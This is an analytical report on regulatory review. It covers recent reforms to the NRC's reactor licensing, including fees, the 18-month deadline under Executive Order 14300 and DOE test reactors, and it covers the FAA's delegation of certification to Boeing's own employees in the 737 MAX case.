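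The drawback of the NRC's hourly fees is that applicants pay more when reviewers are slow or inexperienced. The FDA charges a flat fee and works to a deadline, so it has to absorb the extra work. The first company with a new type of reactor also pays for the NRC to learn about it, and later applicants benefit for free. Because the NRC charges for early discussions too, start-ups may put them off and then submit a weaker application.

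The NRC has little to gain financially from slow reviews, although critics sometimes suggest that it benefits from dragging them out. It does not simply keep the extra fees, because Congress sets its budget and since 1990 has required it to recover most of that budget from the industry. If applicants pay less, the owners of operating reactors generally pay more. But the NRC also loses no money when a review is slow, and a manager with staff to support may prefer billable hours.

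The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* recommends both lower licensing fees and more staff. These proposals conflict unless taxpayers or existing plants cover the shortfall. Congress had already voted in 2024 to cut the hourly rate the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors, in the same law that required the agency to speed up its reviews.

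## The ADVANCE Act and the 18-month deadline for reactor licences

Congress changed the NRC's rules, fees and staffing in two laws, passed in 2019 and 2024. President Trump went further in May 2025 with an order that gave the agency 18 months to decide on any application for a new reactor, and 18 months to rewrite its regulations. Another order that month created a way for test reactors to go ahead without NRC approval.

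### The 2019 and 2024 acts

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor, because the existing ones assumed large water-cooled plants. In *The Urgency of NRC Reform*, Greenwald (2026) recounts that in March 2024 the commissioners told their staff to make major changes to a draft of the rules that she considered flawed. She is president of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors. The NRC published the final rules, Part 53, in March 2026, nearly two years before the legal deadline. Under the 2019 act, the agency also adopted standard timetables for its reviews, but they were not binding.

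President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act in July 2024. It cut the hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors by more than half from 1 October 2025, let the NRC offer incentives to recruit staff, and created prizes to cover the licensing costs of the first companies to apply. Congress also instructed the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. In January 2025 the agency added enabling the use of nuclear technology to its mission statement, which still puts safety and security first.

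Lower fees encourage companies to apply but don't pay for anyone to review the applications. The NRC can use its hiring powers to add review capacity if it has money for salaries. Greenwald therefore wants Congress to give the agency more funding from general taxation.

### Executive Order 14300

The order that Trump signed on 23 May 2025 replaced the voluntary timetables with fixed limits. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and a year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. The clock starts with the first required step and may stop only when the applicant is at fault. This is stricter than the EPA's deadline for new chemicals, which the agency and the company can agree to suspend, although the NRC will presumably judge for itself whether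 an applicant is at fault.

The penalty for lateness is a cap on fees. If the NRC charges $150 an hour and caps the fee at $5 million, the applicant pays for about 33,000 hours of work, and the NRC has to find the money for any further hours elsewhere. This gives managers a reason to finish that they lacked when they could bill without limit. But the owners of existing reactors could have to cover the shortfall when somebody else's review runs late.

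If the NRC misses the deadline, the applicant keeps waiting, because the order does not approve the reactor automatically. Like the FDA, the NRC can also meet its deadline by refusing an application.

The order blames the NRC for the shortage of new reactors. It points out that companies completed 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, while only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. These figures are weak evidence against the NRC, because demand for new reactors had collapsed by then. But the order's goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 does require much faster licensing, because companies would have to open the equivalent of about twelve 1,000-megawatt reactors every year.

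### TerraPower and other reviews

The best-documented recent review is of TerraPower's Natrium reactor, planned for Kemmerer, Wyoming. TerraPower applied for a construction permit in March 2024, and the NRC accepted the application for review on 14 May. The NRC expected to finish its safety evaluation in August 2026, after 27 months, but finished on 1 December 2025, after 18 and a half months, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*. The Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* reports that the safety review cost 11 per cent less than budgeted.

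Greenwald says the permit took 18 months, but that covers only the safety evaluation. The NRC issued the permit on 9 March 2026, almost 22 months after accepting the application and about two years after receiving it, which would have missed the new deadline. TerraPower used the older two-step process, so it still needs a licence to operate the plant. The NRC's new hearing rules generally allow 18 months for each of the two applications, so a company could spend three years under review without the agency missing a deadline.

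It is hard to tell how much the executive order sped up this review. Three months before Trump signed it, the NRC had already finished a draft evaluation a month early and moved its target for the final version to June 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC gives TerraPower good news on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025). In July 2025, after the order, the NRC moved its target for the permit up to the end of that year. It approved the permit about three months after that target but five months ahead of the original schedule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*.

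The financial incentives can't explain much of the gain. The fee cut took effect only two months before the safety evaluation ended, and the rule on fee caps took effect in August 2026, after TerraPower had its permit. Greenwald credits "disciplined project management and clear communication" between the NRC and applicants. TerraPower had also spent years in discussions with the agency before it applied, and the figures above exclude this time. Early meetings can save work by settling what the reviewers need to see, but part of the apparent gain may come from doing work before the official review begins.

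Other reviews were fast too. In a statement on the order's first anniversary, the NRC (2026) reported that it had renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months, its fastest renewal ever. Over the year it had renewed the licences of 18 reactors for another 20 years each. Renewals suit a short deadline because the reviewers know the type of plant and have decades of operating records. Greenwald expected two more construction permits, for the Long Mott and Clinch River projects, to take 18.5 and 17 months. But the NRC recently extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027.

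### The rewrite of the rules

Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC until 23 February 2026 to propose its new regulations and until 23 November to complete them. In March 2026, NRC officials said at a public meeting that they were on target for November, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). They missed that deadline. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, listed 28 rules under the order, 15 of which were not due until 2027.

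By the deadline the NRC had completed at least nine of the 28 rules. Greenwald counted seven in August, and the agency finished two more in October and November. Another four had been due by the end of September, so the total is at most 13 unless the NRC also completed some of the rules planned for 2027. One of those four, which narrows the role of the NRC's safety advisory committee, did not appear until 17 November. It takes effect in February 2027 if nobody raises a serious objection.

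The late rules include the most important ones:

| Subject | NRC published the proposal | Final rule due (as of September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of microreactors and similar low-risk reactors | 1 May 2026 | 26 January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | 7 July 2026 | 8 February 2027 |
| Limits on radiation exposure | 15 July 2026 | 17 February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | 16 July 2026 | 26 February 2027 |

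The rewritten rules also needed White House review, because another of Trump's orders has required independent agencies to submit their significant rules to an office there since February 2025. A tracker by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) shows that one NRC rule, on the use of credit ratings, had been under review for 358 days by 1 September. That rule isn't part of the rewrite, and the published timetables don't show how much the White House delayed the other rules. Public comments and the number of rules also added time. The order that required the rewrite set no penalty for finishing late, so the NRC continued under the old rules.

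The hurry also left less opportunity to consider how the rules fit together. The commissioners had planned a public meeting on the whole set, but in July the chairman, Ho Nieh, wrote to Greenwald that the NRC would rely on staff meetings about each rule instead. Greenwald, who supports the reform, had asked for the joint meeting. A reactor developer has to satisfy the rules on radiation, siting and security together, and a change that looks harmless in one may remove a safeguard that another depends on.

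One of the finished rules sets deadlines for public hearings. According to National Law Review's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Final Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026), it sorts contested cases into three tracks by complexity and requires the officials in charge to issue their decisions on time. The NRC dropped two of its original proposals, which would have restricted which non-lawyers could represent opponents and made opponents argue the substance of their objections before the NRC had agreed to hear them.

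### Test reactors outside the NRC

The Reactor Pilot Program lets companies build and run test reactors with an authorisation from the Department of Energy (DOE) instead of an NRC licence. Its goal was for at least three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the DOE chose 11 projects from 10 companies, which had to pay all their own costs. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) describes five stages of authorisation. The company and the DOE sign a partnership agreement and then an agreement on the safety design. The DOE next approves a preliminary and then a final safety analysis, and checks that the reactor is ready to start.

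Four reactors met the July target. Antares Nuclear's went critical on 4 June, Valar Atomics' on 18 June, Deployable Energy's on 30 June and Aalo Atomics' just after midnight on 4 July. Deployable had joined the programme's successor in April; the other three companies were in the original programme. At least one of the reactors, Antares's, was at a national laboratory, although the goal was for reactors outside the laboratories. The other eight original projects missed the target. Oklo, whose application for a different reactor the NRC had denied in 2022, started up a test reactor in Texas on 5 August, less than a year after construction began.

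These results show that companies can build small reactors very quickly and that the DOE can keep up with them, but they are much weaker evidence about safety. The first tests established only that the chain reaction worked, and a reactor that runs briefly at very low power builds up little radioactive material that could escape. Antares has already dismantled its reactor to make way for one it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027. The DOE approved its first safety analysis for full-power operation only in late October 2026, for a one-megawatt reactor made by Radiant.

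The programme also makes one department responsible for both promotion and safety review, as the AEC was. The DOE selects the projects, has a public deadline to meet and decides whether each reactor is safe to start. It publishes less about these decisions than the NRC does about licences, so outsiders can't easily check them. In November 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would make the DOE disclose more about some of its authorisations (Keith 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*).

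A company that wants to sell power still needs an NRC licence, but the test programme may shorten the NRC's review. Trump's order told the NRC to create a faster path for designs that the DOE or the military had tested, and not to revisit risks that either had already addressed. The NRC finalised a rule for this on 22 October 2026, and guidance for applicants followed on 23 November. Applicants can reuse their test data and safety analyses, but they must identify every difference between the test reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety, including differences in the site, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

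Supporters of the rule, such as Valar Atomics and the Heritage Foundation, argued that the traditional route was slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared it would bypass civilian oversight. Some commenters pointed out that military data might be classified and that the DOE accepts different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that its standards had not changed, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports. It added wording to the rule to make this clear.

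The time the rule saves will depend on how the NRC applies it. If its reviewers check the DOE's analysis from the beginning, they will gain useful data but still have to do most of the work. If they accept the DOE's conclusions without checking them, the review will be much faster, but in practice the DOE will have made part of the licensing decision. A test of a small core at low power also can't establish how a larger plant would behave in an accident, so the NRC would have to do that part of the review itself or skip it.

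### Staff losses and political control

The order required the NRC to cut its staff but allowed some teams, including those that license new reactors, to grow. The agency was already losing people faster than usual when the White House proposed a budget for fiscal 2027 that would remove nearly 200 more full-time posts. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". New recruits may become good reviewers in time, but until then the agency has less capacity than its headcount suggests. The House has passed a bill that would let the NRC pay some of its staff more.

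The NRC is also narrowing the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts that has examined reactor applications since the 1950s. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would concentrate on new or especially important safety questions, and the commissioners would no longer have to send it licence renewals. The committee would lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research. Its chairman supported the change. It makes sense to keep scarce experts for unfamiliar designs, but somebody first has to recognise which problems are new. The NRC expects to save only about $390,000 a year, so the main benefit would have to be faster decisions.

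Congress set up the NRC to be independent, but in September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that Trump's orders had compromised that independence, partly because the agency now has to submit its rules for White House approval. Nieh rejected this in an interview with Reuters, saying that the NRC still made its own regulatory decisions and would take longer than 18 months if safety required it (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

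Nieh's answer is more convincing for individual licences than for the rules. The order doesn't let the White House decide applications, but White House review of the rules can influence what every applicant has to prove. The order also directed the NRC on some technical questions. For example, it described the standard model of radiation risk, which assumes that even the smallest dose does some harm, as scientifically unsound and directed the NRC to reconsider using it. Greenwald welcomes most of the reforms but wants only technical experts to write and review the regulations, a condition that White House review doesn't meet.

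There is good evidence that some reviews have become faster, but almost none on whether they are still as careful. Work on TerraPower's plant has barely begun, and no commercial reactor approved on the new timetable is running. Even after such reactors open, accidents will be too rare to show whether reviews have become less careful. If the chance of a serious accident were one in 10,000 per reactor per year and hasty reviews doubled it, ten reactors running for 20 years would have about a 4 per cent chance of an accident instead of 2 per cent, so there would most likely be none in either case. Design errors that inspectors find during construction, and minor failures that operators report in the first years, would give earlier evidence, as long as the NRC keeps enough experienced inspectors to notice them.

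## How the FAA came to rely on Boeing's own employees

The FAA leaves most of the checking of a new airliner to employees of the company that builds it, whereas the FDA, the EPA and the NRC rely mainly on their own staff to judge applications. Boeing's 737 MAX went through the FAA's system. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after new flight-control software pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

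### What the FAA certifies

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021), an airliner needs several approvals before it can carry passengers. A type certificate confirms that the design meets safety standards. A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer's factories and quality controls can reproduce that design reliably. Each plane also needs its own airworthiness certificate. Nobody may operate the aircraft until the process is complete.

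A manufacturer that changes an existing design can apply for an amended type certificate. The FAA then examines only the changes and the areas they affect. Boeing received its first 737 certificate in 1967, and the FAA has amended it for each later model.

A type certificate usually takes five to eight years, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel that the transportation secretary set up after the crashes. The company first presents its design, and the FAA decides which rules apply. If no rule covers a new feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The company then submits plans listing the analyses, inspections and tests it will use to prove that the design meets each rule.

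The company has to show that it complies, and someone acting for the government has to examine the evidence and formally find that it does. The type certificate depends on a very large number of these findings, which cover everything from single components to the behaviour of the whole aircraft. The 737 MAX needed only an amendment to a type certificate, but that still required 93 detailed certification plans and 129 flight test plans. The FAA can make a finding itself or delegate it to a designee, a private person authorised to act on its behalf.

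### From individual designees to a company unit

The US government appointed its first aviation designees in 1927 to carry out medical examinations. After Congress passed a law on designees in 1938, the government also appointed engineers and factory inspectors. Some Boeing engineers served as designees for the 707 in the 1950s.

Under this older system, the FAA appointed each engineer individually and assigned an adviser who observed the engineer's work, read the paperwork and rated the results. Some of these engineers were independent consultants, but others worked for the manufacturer whose designs they judged, so the conflict of interest is much older than the present system.

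The government also began delegating to whole companies in 1956, and Boeing used early forms of this arrangement to certify a version of its 777 in the early 2000s. In 1998 an advisory committee recommended a broader programme, which the FAA created by a rule in 2005 and called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Under ODA, a company runs a unit of its own employees who make findings for the FAA. Boeing moved to ODA in 2009.

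Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated how this worked at Boeing and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The table combines their account with the Special Committee's.

| | Individual designee | Member of Boeing's ODA unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the person | The FAA | Boeing, under procedures that the FAA has approved |
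| Who supervises the work | An FAA adviser | Boeing, while an FAA team audits the unit |
| Who talks to the FAA | The designee, regularly | Mainly Boeing's managers and advisers |
| Who pays | The manufacturer or another client | Boeing |

The FAA changed how Boeing's designees communicated with it, partly because answering their many questions took up its experts' time. Under ODA, Boeing's managers and advisers collected the questions and passed them on to the agency. This freed some review capacity, but the FAA lost a source of information. An international panel that reviewed the 737 MAX for the FAA found that ODA unit members could contact the agency directly only to clarify an accepted method of showing compliance. An engineer with a broader concern about a design had to raise it inside the company, and no rule required anyone to report it to the FAA.

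As safeguards, engineers in a unit need eight years of increasingly responsible experience, and the company must protect them from interference and give them a way to report pressure anonymously. The Special Committee thought these safeguards made it wrong to call delegation "self-certification", although the company itself has to operate most of them.

A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone. It may never have been very strong, because the FAA rarely removed anyone. In one case described by the House committee, the agency became concerned about a designee's work in 1997 but did not end his appointment until 2001. The loss of regular contact with an FAA adviser probably mattered more, because an adviser could correct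 a poor judgement long before the FAA had grounds to dismiss anyone.

### How few people oversaw Boeing

The FAA office that oversees Boeing had 45 employees in 2019, according to the international panel. Of these, 24 were engineers, six of them senior. The transportation department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, counted 42 employees and 23 engineers. Both the panel and the inspector general put Boeing's unit at about 1,500 members. The Special Committee counted 1,399, of whom 1,004 worked on engineering.

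Boeing's unit therefore had about 42 engineering members for every FAA engineer in the office. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because specialists from other parts of the FAA also worked on Boeing's aircraft. But the office's engineers had to supervise Boeing's unit and also review the items the FAA had not delegated. The panel found only two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of them new engineers with little experience of certification.

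The earliest figure for the share of work delegated comes from GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993). The later ones come from the inspector general.

| Date | Work counted | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Certification activities | Up to 95% |
| 2013 | Tasks on the 737 MAX | 28 of 87 (32%) |
| November 2016 | Tasks on the 737 MAX | 79 of 91 (87%) |
| 2018 | Certification activities at four US manufacturers | About 94% |

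These figures count different things, and the tasks range from trivial to vital. Even so, manufacturers' employees were already doing up to 95 per cent of the work twelve years before the ODA rule. ODA gave companies more control over the employees who made the findings, but it can't have greatly increased the share of findings those employees made.

The rise in delegation during the 737 MAX project has two competing explanations. The Special Committee considered it normal for the FAA to delegate more work as it became familiar with a design and confident in the company. The House committee blamed a shortage of FAA staff. We can't tell which is right from the totals alone, because trust and a staff shortage would both lead the FAA to delegate more as the deadline approached.

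### Why delegation grew

From 2013 to 2017 the FAA issued about 17,800 approvals of designs, parts and equipment, while also monitoring the safety of aircraft already in service. It had about 1,340 certification staff, compared with about 7,500 designees. The Special Committee warned that without delegation or many more technical staff, the FAA would "suppress industry under a regulatory backlog".

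That warning depends on the FAA's budget staying fixed. Delegation was cheaper, but the agency had other ways to avoid a backlog. It could have replaced Boeing's unit members one for one by roughly doubling its certification staff. That would have been expensive, but the FDA managed a comparable expansion with the help of user fees. The FAA could also have left routine findings to designees and hired only enough engineers to examine the difficult ones and supervise the designees.

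The FAA also lacked expertise, which it could not fix simply by hiring more people. In 1980 the National Academy of Sciences found that the agency's certification staff were far less competent than the industry engineers they regulated. In 1993 GAO told Congress that the FAA had still not given those staff the guidance, expert help and training they needed to catch up. The Special Committee cited the same gap in arguing for delegation. It reasoned that engineers who join the FAA from industry gradually lose touch with new technology, whereas designees work with it every day.

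Delegation can also widen this gap. Engineers learn to judge designs by examining them, so they get less practice when they delegate nearly all the findings. The international panel suspected that this had happened on the 737 MAX, where the FAA's engineers may have been too little involved to understand what they were assessing. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2019 and 2020, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing toy guns to a knife fight. As its engineers lose expertise, the FAA has even more reason to rely on the company, and it may no longer know enough to recognise which findings it should keep for itself.

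Congress and the industry also wanted faster decisions. The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 required the agency to work with industry on problems in its certification process. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's ODA jointly led the committee that the agency set up to do this. The committee recommended more delegation, and by March 2017 companies could also approve data on noise and emissions, as well as instructions for keeping aircraft airworthy.

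The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 went further by requiring the agency to set performance goals for certification and make progress towards "full utilization" of delegation. It also created an office to improve the supervision of ODA units and an expert panel to review them. In 2020, Congress repealed the provisions meant to speed up certification and expand delegation. Those provisions can't have affected the original approval of the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017.

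The shortages of staff and expertise are a better explanation than either law for why the FAA originally delegated so much, because GAO's figure of 95 per cent is much older than both laws. Pressure for speed better explains why the FAA extended delegation after 2012, when auditors had already found that it was not supervising its delegates properly.

### The case for delegation

Supporters point out that delegation is normal in aviation. Canada and the European Union use forms of it too, and the US Congress has repeatedly reviewed and endorsed it. In 1973 Representative Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, replied that the few known problems generally came from how the FAA had applied delegation, not from the idea itself.

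In principle, delegation also lets the FAA concentrate its scarce reviewers on new technology and anything critical to safety, while designees handle familiar, low-risk items. The FAA must still make some decisions itself, including granting exemptions from the rules and setting special conditions for unusual designs.

The strongest evidence in the system's favour is the safety record. Deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019, according to the Special Committee. Only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline between 2010 and 2018. Manufacturers' employees were making most of the compliance findings throughout this period, so heavy delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

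The record is weaker evidence on whether delegation made flying safer. The comparison starts from an unusually bad year, when the crashes of ValuJet flight 592 and TWA flight 800 killed 340 people. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also reduced deaths. Because the figures cover only US airlines, they leave out both 737 MAX crashes in fiscal 2019, which involved FAA-certified aircraft flown by an Indonesian and an Ethiopian airline.

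In 1993 GAO gave much of the credit for limiting design problems to manufacturers' commitment to safety and technical skill, and it questioned how much the FAA took part. If GAO was right, the good record was partly due to the companies' own care, so it could not show that the FAA would catch a serious mistake if a company became less careful.

### Warnings before the crashes

In November 2011, two years after Boeing's ODA unit began work, the inspector general reported that the FAA had not properly trained its engineers to enforce the rules under the new system. Some of its offices were failing to track or deal with delegates who did poor work. The inspector general also noted that ODA had greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who acted on its behalf.

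In January 2013, lithium batteries caught fire on two of Boeing's new 787s, one of them in Boston after landing. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide for three and a half months, until Boeing enclosed the battery in a metal box. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and that the FAA had missed this in its review.

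Boeing had used its ODA unit to certify the 787, but delegation was only part of the problem. The FAA was supposed to examine the battery closely because it was new technology, and the agency's own review missed the flaw. Keeping more work inside the FAA would have helped only if its reviewers had known enough to question Boeing's assumptions.

By 2015 the FAA had 13 open enforcement investigations into Boeing, mostly because the company had not corrected known problems or had been slow to report them. Boeing settled all of them that December, paying $12 million and agreeing to pay up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. These were small sums for a company that had earned over $80 billion in gross profit since 2010. The FAA had also found that employees who were supposed to represent it were representing Boeing. Under the settlement, the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA programme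 promised not to advocate for the company.

The inspector general audited the FAA's supervision of ODA units the same year and found that the agency had no adequate method to determine how many staff it needed. Its inspectors and engineers were not focusing on the greatest risks, and many of the faults they reported were minor, such as paperwork errors. The FAA employees' unions told GAO that there were already too few people to oversee the existing designees. In its next review, in March 2017, however, GAO reported progress, including new training for the staff who supervised audits and a scorecard for measuring results.

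In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the unit members who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a finding. It became public only after a whistleblower gave it to the House committee. Two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme told investigators that they had known about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

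The most specific warning came in February 2017 from three unions representing FAA staff. They said a planned reorganisation of the agency would cut its engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent and rely more on audits after the findings had been made. They argued that these late audits would probably miss unsafe features and that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own designs correctly. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but the inspector general had already found similar weaknesses in the FAA's audits. The FAA certified the 737 MAX a month later and carried out the reorganisation in July.

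## The certification of the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Investigators agree on the technical fault that led to both crashes but disagree about whether delegation was to blame. The answer depends on what Boeing's employees and the FAA's own engineers knew while the design was changing.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger and more efficient engines than earlier 737s. Because the aircraft sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward. When the nose was tilted steeply up relative to the oncoming air, the engine casings produced extra lift ahead of the wing, which pushed the nose up further. This made the pilot's control column easier to pull as the aircraft neared a stall, in which the wing loses lift, although safety rules require the column to become harder to pull.

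Boeing corrected the feel of the control column with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

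Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to older 737s. Airlines would save money if their pilots could switch to it after a short computer course, without time in a flight simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moved the stabilizer automatically. The minutes, obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, record a warning that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A member of Boeing's ODA unit, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed to the plan. The same year, managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed display that pilots could compare with the measured speed.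 They worried about its cost and about having to train pilots in simulators.

### One sensor and a four-second assumption

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them at a time, so a single false reading could cause it to push the nose down in normal flight. Boeing relied on the pilots to recognise the problem, correct it with the electric trim switches on the control column, and if necessary cut the power to the stabiliser.

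Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the international panel that reviewed the aircraft for the FAA. The figure came from guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognise a failure and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

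The panel found no study that supported the guidance. The three-second allowance goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, whereas airline pilots may face it without warning while several alarms sound. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the failure.

Boeing had similar evidence of its own from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that any of the four ODA unit members who knew about the test had told the FAA, though Boeing had no legal duty to disclose it.

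### How MCAS became more powerful

MCAS was originally meant only for tight turns at high speed. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, so a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not trigger it alone. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. Engineers extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. They also removed the g-force condition, because a slow approach to a stall does not produce a high g-force.

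The higher limit made the assumption about pilots far more important. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would have reached the old limit in 2.2 seconds and stopped, however slowly the pilot reacted, but it took about 9.3 seconds to reach the new one. A pilot who responded after four seconds had to correct 1.1 degrees of movement, and one who took ten seconds had to correct the full 2.5. If the sensor was still giving a false reading, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot stopped using the trim switches. Boeing decided that several activations were no worse than one because it assumed pilots would fully undo each of them.

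The safety rules classify failures by their consequences as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the worse the consequence, the rarer the failure has to be. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, the rules would not have allowed a single sensor failure to cause such an activation.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also objected to how Boeing calculated the risk in extreme manoeuvres. The limit for a hazardous failure was one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance that MCAS would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in such conditions. MCAS itself could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for showing that a system was safe enough.

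Boeing didn't redo its safety assessment after it extended MCAS to low speeds. The last assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which included only the high-speed version. Engineers added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need for an update.

### What the FAA knew

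The FAA at first delegated 35 of the 93 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Special Committee. It kept the approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, through several years of review. Insurance Journal (2020), citing a timeline by the transportation department's inspector general, reports that the FAA delegated the final approval of MCAS to Boeing late in the process. The FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the Lion Air crash, when some of them first learned how all of it worked.

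The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certification did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The Special Committee stresses that the FAA tested MCAS in flight, but such a test mainly shows how the system behaves when it works. The rules did not require tests that combined a mechanical failure with a human error.

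Boeing's paperwork made the danger hard to see. The company had revised documents written for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from the papers submitted to the agency which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

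In March 2016 two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The officials who agreed to the removal did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. As a result, the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully understand MCAS.

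### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Bali. The sensor gave a false reading on the next flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, realised what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain's maintenance report did not mention the stabilizer or that the crew had cut its power.

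The next morning another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. The earlier flight showed that pilots could survive the failure, but its crew had an extra pilot to help. Neither crew had a manual that explained MCAS.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for handling a stabilizer that moved by itself. In an analysis the following month, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

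On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in six minutes. The pilots cut the power to the stabilizer, as the procedure required, but could not move the stabilizer back with the manual wheel, which becomes harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up and as the stabilizer moves further from its normal position. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had.

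The FAA (2022) later listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated activations and how far it moved the stabilizer among the system's safety issues. Airline maintenance and the pilots' actions also contributed to the crashes, but Boeing had designed a system that could overwhelm a crew when one sensor failed.

### Pressure at Boeing and at the FAA

In Boeing's internal survey of November 2016, more than a third of the ODA unit members who responded said they felt undue pressure. That share could overstate the problem if people under pressure were more likely to respond, or understate it if they were afraid to respond. The survey also covered people working on aircraft other than the 737 MAX.

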